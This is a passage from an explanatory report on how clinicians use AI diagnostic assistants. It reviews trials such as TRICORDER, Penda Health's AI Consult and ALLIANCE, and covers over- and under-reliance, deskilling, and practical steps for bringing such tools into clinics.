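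Perfect self-reliance would add less than one point to that score, because the clinician has only three right answers to keep when the assistant is wrong. Accepting all of the assistant's right answers would add about nine points. Even a clinician who always kept those three answers would have to adopt more than 87% of the assistant's corrections to beat it. The three cases could still be the ones in which a mistake does the most harm, so a hospital should look at them before deciding that nobody needs to check them.

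### A checklist for reading a study

1. Which AI did the researchers test, and when? A weak model from 2022 may still show how people react to errors, but it says little about how often today's assistants make them.
2. Did the study measure the clinicians alone, the AI alone and the pair on the same cases?
3. Are there separate results for right and wrong advice, and how many wrong answers did each clinician see? Two or three are too few to say much about one clinician's resistance to errors.
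4. How often was the AI wrong, compared with how often it will be wrong in the reader's own clinic?
5. If the researchers report reliance, did they record an answer before the advice, and could the clinicians have changed their minds for another reason?
6. If they claim that clinicians understood the assistant, did they ask them to predict its errors, or only whether they trusted it?
7. Did one group get better answers from the AI as well as a different explanation?
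8. How many clinicians took part, as opposed to how many answers they gave?
9. Did the clinicians have time to learn how the assistant behaves, and did they find out when it was wrong?
10. Does the score reflect what matters to patients, including the difference between a missed disease and a false alarm?

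## Bringing the assistant into routine clinical work

In a vignette study, clinicians get a complete case and a reason to read the assistant's answer. In a clinic, the patient may have left out the most important symptom, the next patient is waiting, and the clinician may never open the assistant. Explanations and rules of action can only help clinicians who see them, so researchers running a field trial have to establish whether clinicians used the assistant before they can conclude much else.

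### An AI stethoscope that many practices stopped using

In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 96 British general practices to receive AI stethoscopes and training, and 109 to carry on as usual. Clinicians given the stethoscope decided when to use it. The device recorded 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical activity, and three algorithms then gave a yes or no for atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), valve disease and a reduced ejection fraction (the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat).

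After 12 months, practices with the AI stethoscope were diagnosing new heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of practices without it (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). They had used it for 12,725 examinations. By then, 70% of the practices had stopped using it or used it infrequently, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026). Pillay reports in *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!* that nearly 40% had stopped altogether and that five practices made 34% of the recordings. The other 91 practices therefore averaged about 92 examinations each over the year, fewer than two a week.

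The researchers blame practical obstacles. In Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Kelshiker says the device added steps and did not fit well with practices' electronic records. Pillay reports that clinicians had to enter the results by hand and sometimes struggled to get a clean signal. When asked what would make them use the device more, clinicians ranked a link to the patient record above payment.

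None of those published reasons for the low use concerns doctors' understanding of the tool, so they don't show whether misunderstanding contributed. Doctors could easily misunderstand its results in two ways. A blood test or heart scan showed that two-thirds of the patients it flagged did not have heart failure, so a doctor who expects a flag to mean heart failure may stop using the device after a few false alarms. The algorithm also looks only for a reduced ejection fraction, which some patients with heart failure don't have, so a negative result doesn't rule the disease out.

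Patients examined with the stethoscope did get more diagnoses. Pillay reports that heart failure was detected at 2.33 times the rate in similar patients who were not examined with it. Much of this difference probably comes from which patients the doctors chose to examine, which is a reason for caution about supporters' conclusion that the device works and the only problem was getting people to use it. The practices with stethoscopes recorded 1,342 new cases of heart failure, or about 1.9 per 1,000 registered patients. If the people examined had only average risk, multiplying their diagnoses by 2.33 would have added about 32 cases, a rise of 2% that the trial could easily have missed. But doctors mostly listen to the hearts of people they are worried about. If those people had four times the average risk, the device would have added about 130 cases, a rise of roughly 11%, which is outside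 the trial's confidence interval.

An earlier American trial had a better result with an algorithm that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs). *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* reports that the trial included 120 primary care teams and 22,641 patients. Teams with the AI diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients, versus 1.6% for the others, without ordering significantly more heart scans. The AI's result appeared in the ECG report, and an alert in the record recommended a scan. Pillay credits this integration for the difference from TRICORDER. He may be right, but the American patients were having an ECG anyway. The British doctors had to decide to use a new device, and a software link to the record would not have removed that decision.

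### Advice inside the patient record

Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, provide much of Kenya's primary care. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), reports on 103 of them at 16 clinics run by Penda Health. Between April and July 2025, about half had a tool called AI Consult in the patient record. It used GPT-4o, a model much weaker than those of late 2026, to check the notes as the officer filled them in, without being asked. It showed green for no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one.

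Penda had learned from an earlier version how much the timing of advice matters. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes the need for the assistant to step in at key decisions without causing alert fatigue, in which clinicians see so many warnings that they stop reading them.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care and missed diagnoses. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officer had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment matters because some clinics had far more patients in one group than in the other. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so the result makes a large benefit unlikely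 but does not rule out a modest one.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 records were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had AI Consult. But officers could copy its suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may be in what they wrote rather than the care they gave. Prescribing of antibiotics and malaria drugs did not clearly improve.

The trial also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. They judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 918, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. Even if these included all 195 cases of full adherence, the officer had ignored or only partly followed the advice in the other 521. Since nearly all the advice was sound, the main problem in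 these clinics seems to be under-reliance.

It is unclear why the officers held back. Some may not have believed the advice, and others may have known something about the patient that wasn't in the notes. A better explanation would help with the first problem but not the second. The review covered only red alerts, so it can't show how often AI Consult displayed green when something was wrong.

Clinicians may stop using a tool even after they first take it up. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) reports on a pilot in a hospital emergency department, where use fell steadily over four weeks. Newborn units in rural Kenya had more success with an assistant that worked without a reliable internet connection and came with coaching. According to *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn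 protocols*, 50 trained staff used it for 550 babies. Experts rated 75% of its recommendations correct and 15% partly correct, and 92% of users called it useful. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the coaching made the difference.

### Saving time and effort without better diagnoses

Busy clinicians may value an assistant that saves time even if it doesn't make them more accurate. Prof. Valmed, a language-model assistant, has had the CE mark since March 2025, which allows its makers to sell it in the European Union for medical use. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a trial called ALLIANCE, in which 82 physicians in Germany and Norway diagnosed three published cases of rare rheumatic disease. Physicians using Prof. Valmed took an average of 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds for those using their usual resources. Their first-choice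 diagnoses were right 33.3% of the time with Prof. Valmed and 35.0% with the usual resources.

Both groups gave a diagnosis before using any help. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives their starting accuracy as 22.2% and 23.3%, so looking things up the usual way helped as much as the AI did. Prof. Valmed alone also scored 33.3%, so physicians couldn't gain much by following it. The researchers saw signs of substantial over-reliance. Its users' average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, more than their accuracy did. About two-thirds called it trustworthy, but only 36% found it easy to fix mistakes when using it.

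The benefit of the saved time depends on how the physician uses it. Two minutes spent examining the patient could be more useful than two minutes of searching, but a physician who is wrong and newly confident may skip the test that would have exposed the error. Three difficult cases on paper can't show which happens in practice. They are also weak evidence about common diseases, which physicians and software both diagnose correctly more often.

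Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, also found lower effort and higher confidence with AICare, an assistant with many built-in explanations. AICare estimates the risk of death for dialysis patients and of early birth for women expecting more than one baby. It plots the risk over time, lists the measurements that contributed most, and adds a summary written by a DeepSeek language model. The researchers call their work a real-world study because the hospitals already use AICare, but the experiment took place in a quiet office, where 16 clinicians and students judged ten past cases, five with AICare and five with a plain table of the same data.

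| | Plain table | AICare |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived workload, 0 to 100 | 47.5 | 41.6 |
| Confidence, 1 to 5 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Accuracy (8 participants) | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The accuracy figures represent 25 and 29 right answers out of 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Senior clinicians inspected more of the data behind the predictions than junior ones and took slightly longer with AICare. The three junior clinicians whose screens the researchers recorded took about a third less time with it and did less checking. Three people are too few to generalize from, but the pattern is worth testing in a larger study.

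The explanations did help some clinicians find faults. One chief physician noticed that the summary had flagged digestive disease in a patient whose record showed none. Another distrusted the weight that AICare gave to cystatin C, a marker of kidney function. A third became curious about sodium, which she did not usually consider. A resident pointed out that AICare had no information about swelling or changes in mental state, which a doctor would notice at the bedside.

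Zhu and colleagues did not include a group that saw the predictions without the explanations, so the lower workload could have come from the predictions, the explanations, or just replacing a table with a chart.

### Keeping the ability to diagnose alone

Clinicians who lose the ability to diagnose without help will miss more of the assistant's errors. Agweyu and colleagues warn that sustained reliance on automated reasoning could erode clinicians' skills. They cite *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies at several centres.

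The study was observational, so other changes at the same time, such as in workload or the kinds of patients, may have affected the results. It gives hospitals good reason to measure how well doctors perform without AI, but it doesn't establish how much skill doctors lose or how quickly.

Students may not acquire the skill in the first place. Bihorac, the physician whose essay described the false ALS recommendation, also reports on a 2026 preprint about fourth-year medical students in China. One AI gave answers on request, and another only asked students to explain their reasoning. A week after the researchers withdrew the tools, the students diagnosed one difficult case alone.

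| How students had started | Right diagnosis a week later |
|---|---|
| AI that only asked for their reasoning | 24.6% |
| AI that gave answers on request | 14.4% |
| No AI | 9% |

The result supports teaching with questions, but it does not show that getting answers from an AI harms students, since those who could get answers did better than those with no AI. The analysis also left out 107 of the 496 students randomised, and the study tested skill narrowly, using a single case.

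A department that measures only the decisions clinicians make with the assistant can easily miss a loss of skill. In the earlier worked example, the clinician was right on 75 of 100 cases alone, the assistant on 85 and the pair on 84. Suppose the clinician's unaided score falls to 65, with both right on 60 cases, only the assistant on 25 and only the clinician on 5. Suppose the clinician also trusts the assistant more, and now accepts 90% of its right corrections and keeps only half of their own right answers when it contradicts them. The pair then scores 60 + 22.5 + 2.5 = 85. The department's results have improved by one case, but the clinician can now catch at most 5 of the assistant's 15 errors, down from 10.

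A loss of diagnostic skill would become obvious only when the assistant was unavailable or began to make new kinds of errors. A department can detect it sooner by having clinicians diagnose some cases without the assistant every month and comparing the results over time. These sessions also provide practice, although nobody has established how much clinicians need to keep their skills.

### What a clinic has to arrange

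The clinic first has to decide where the assistant's output appears. The evidence favours showing it on the screen or in the report that clinicians already use, provided the software fills in the result automatically. If the clinic wants an independent first opinion, it can hide the output until the clinician has entered one. This adds a step, and TRICORDER suggests that clinicians tolerate few of those, so hiding the output makes most sense for difficult or dangerous cases.

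Interruptions should be rare enough that clinicians read them. AI Consult's colours rank problems by severity, so a clinic could let only red alerts interrupt the consultation. Clinicians need to know what the colours mean, though. In AI Consult, red means that the software has found a serious problem in the notes, while in the Pakistani trial described earlier, a red light meant that the advice was doubtful. A doctor who moved between the two systems could easily misread a red signal.

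Someone also has to have time set aside to review disagreements. A senior clinician could review a small random sample each week, asking, as the Kenyan experts did, whether the advice was sound and whether the clinician's response was justified. The sample should also include cases where the software found no problem. If clinicians keep rejecting sound advice of one kind, the clinic can explain that kind better. If the advice is often wrong, the clinic can warn users and report the fault to the developer.

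Reminders should appear with the result they concern, because clinicians forget much of what they read before first use. With the AI stethoscope, a positive result could come with the note "About two in three patients flagged for heart failure do not have it. Arrange a blood test." A negative result could say "This does not rule out heart failure with a normal ejection fraction." Each note takes a few seconds to read and guides the doctor's next step. A clinic would have to update the figure in the first note if its own rate of false alarms were different.

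### Testing transparency with real patients

None of these trials and deployments tested the effect of transparency. TRICORDER, the American ECG trial and the Kenyan trial compared clinicians who had a tool with clinicians who did not. ALLIANCE made the same comparison on written cases. The emergency department and the newborn units only tried out a tool. AICare gave clinicians many explanations, but its experiment can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the predictions.

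A clinic that already uses an assistant could run the missing test of transparency fairly cheaply. In a system like AI Consult, every officer would still receive alerts, and a randomly chosen half would also see the guideline behind each one. Reviewers who didn't know which officers saw the guidelines would judge the advice and how the officers responded to it. Comparing these responses would be much easier than comparing treatment failures, which affected only about 2% of patients.

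Such a trial could show whether explanations reduce under-reliance, but it would show much less about over-reliance. Only 42 of the 1,000 red alerts in Kenya contained unsound advice, so each group would have only about 21. Researchers can't plant errors in the care of real patients, so to study over-reliance they would have to review many thousands of alerts or go back to vignettes.
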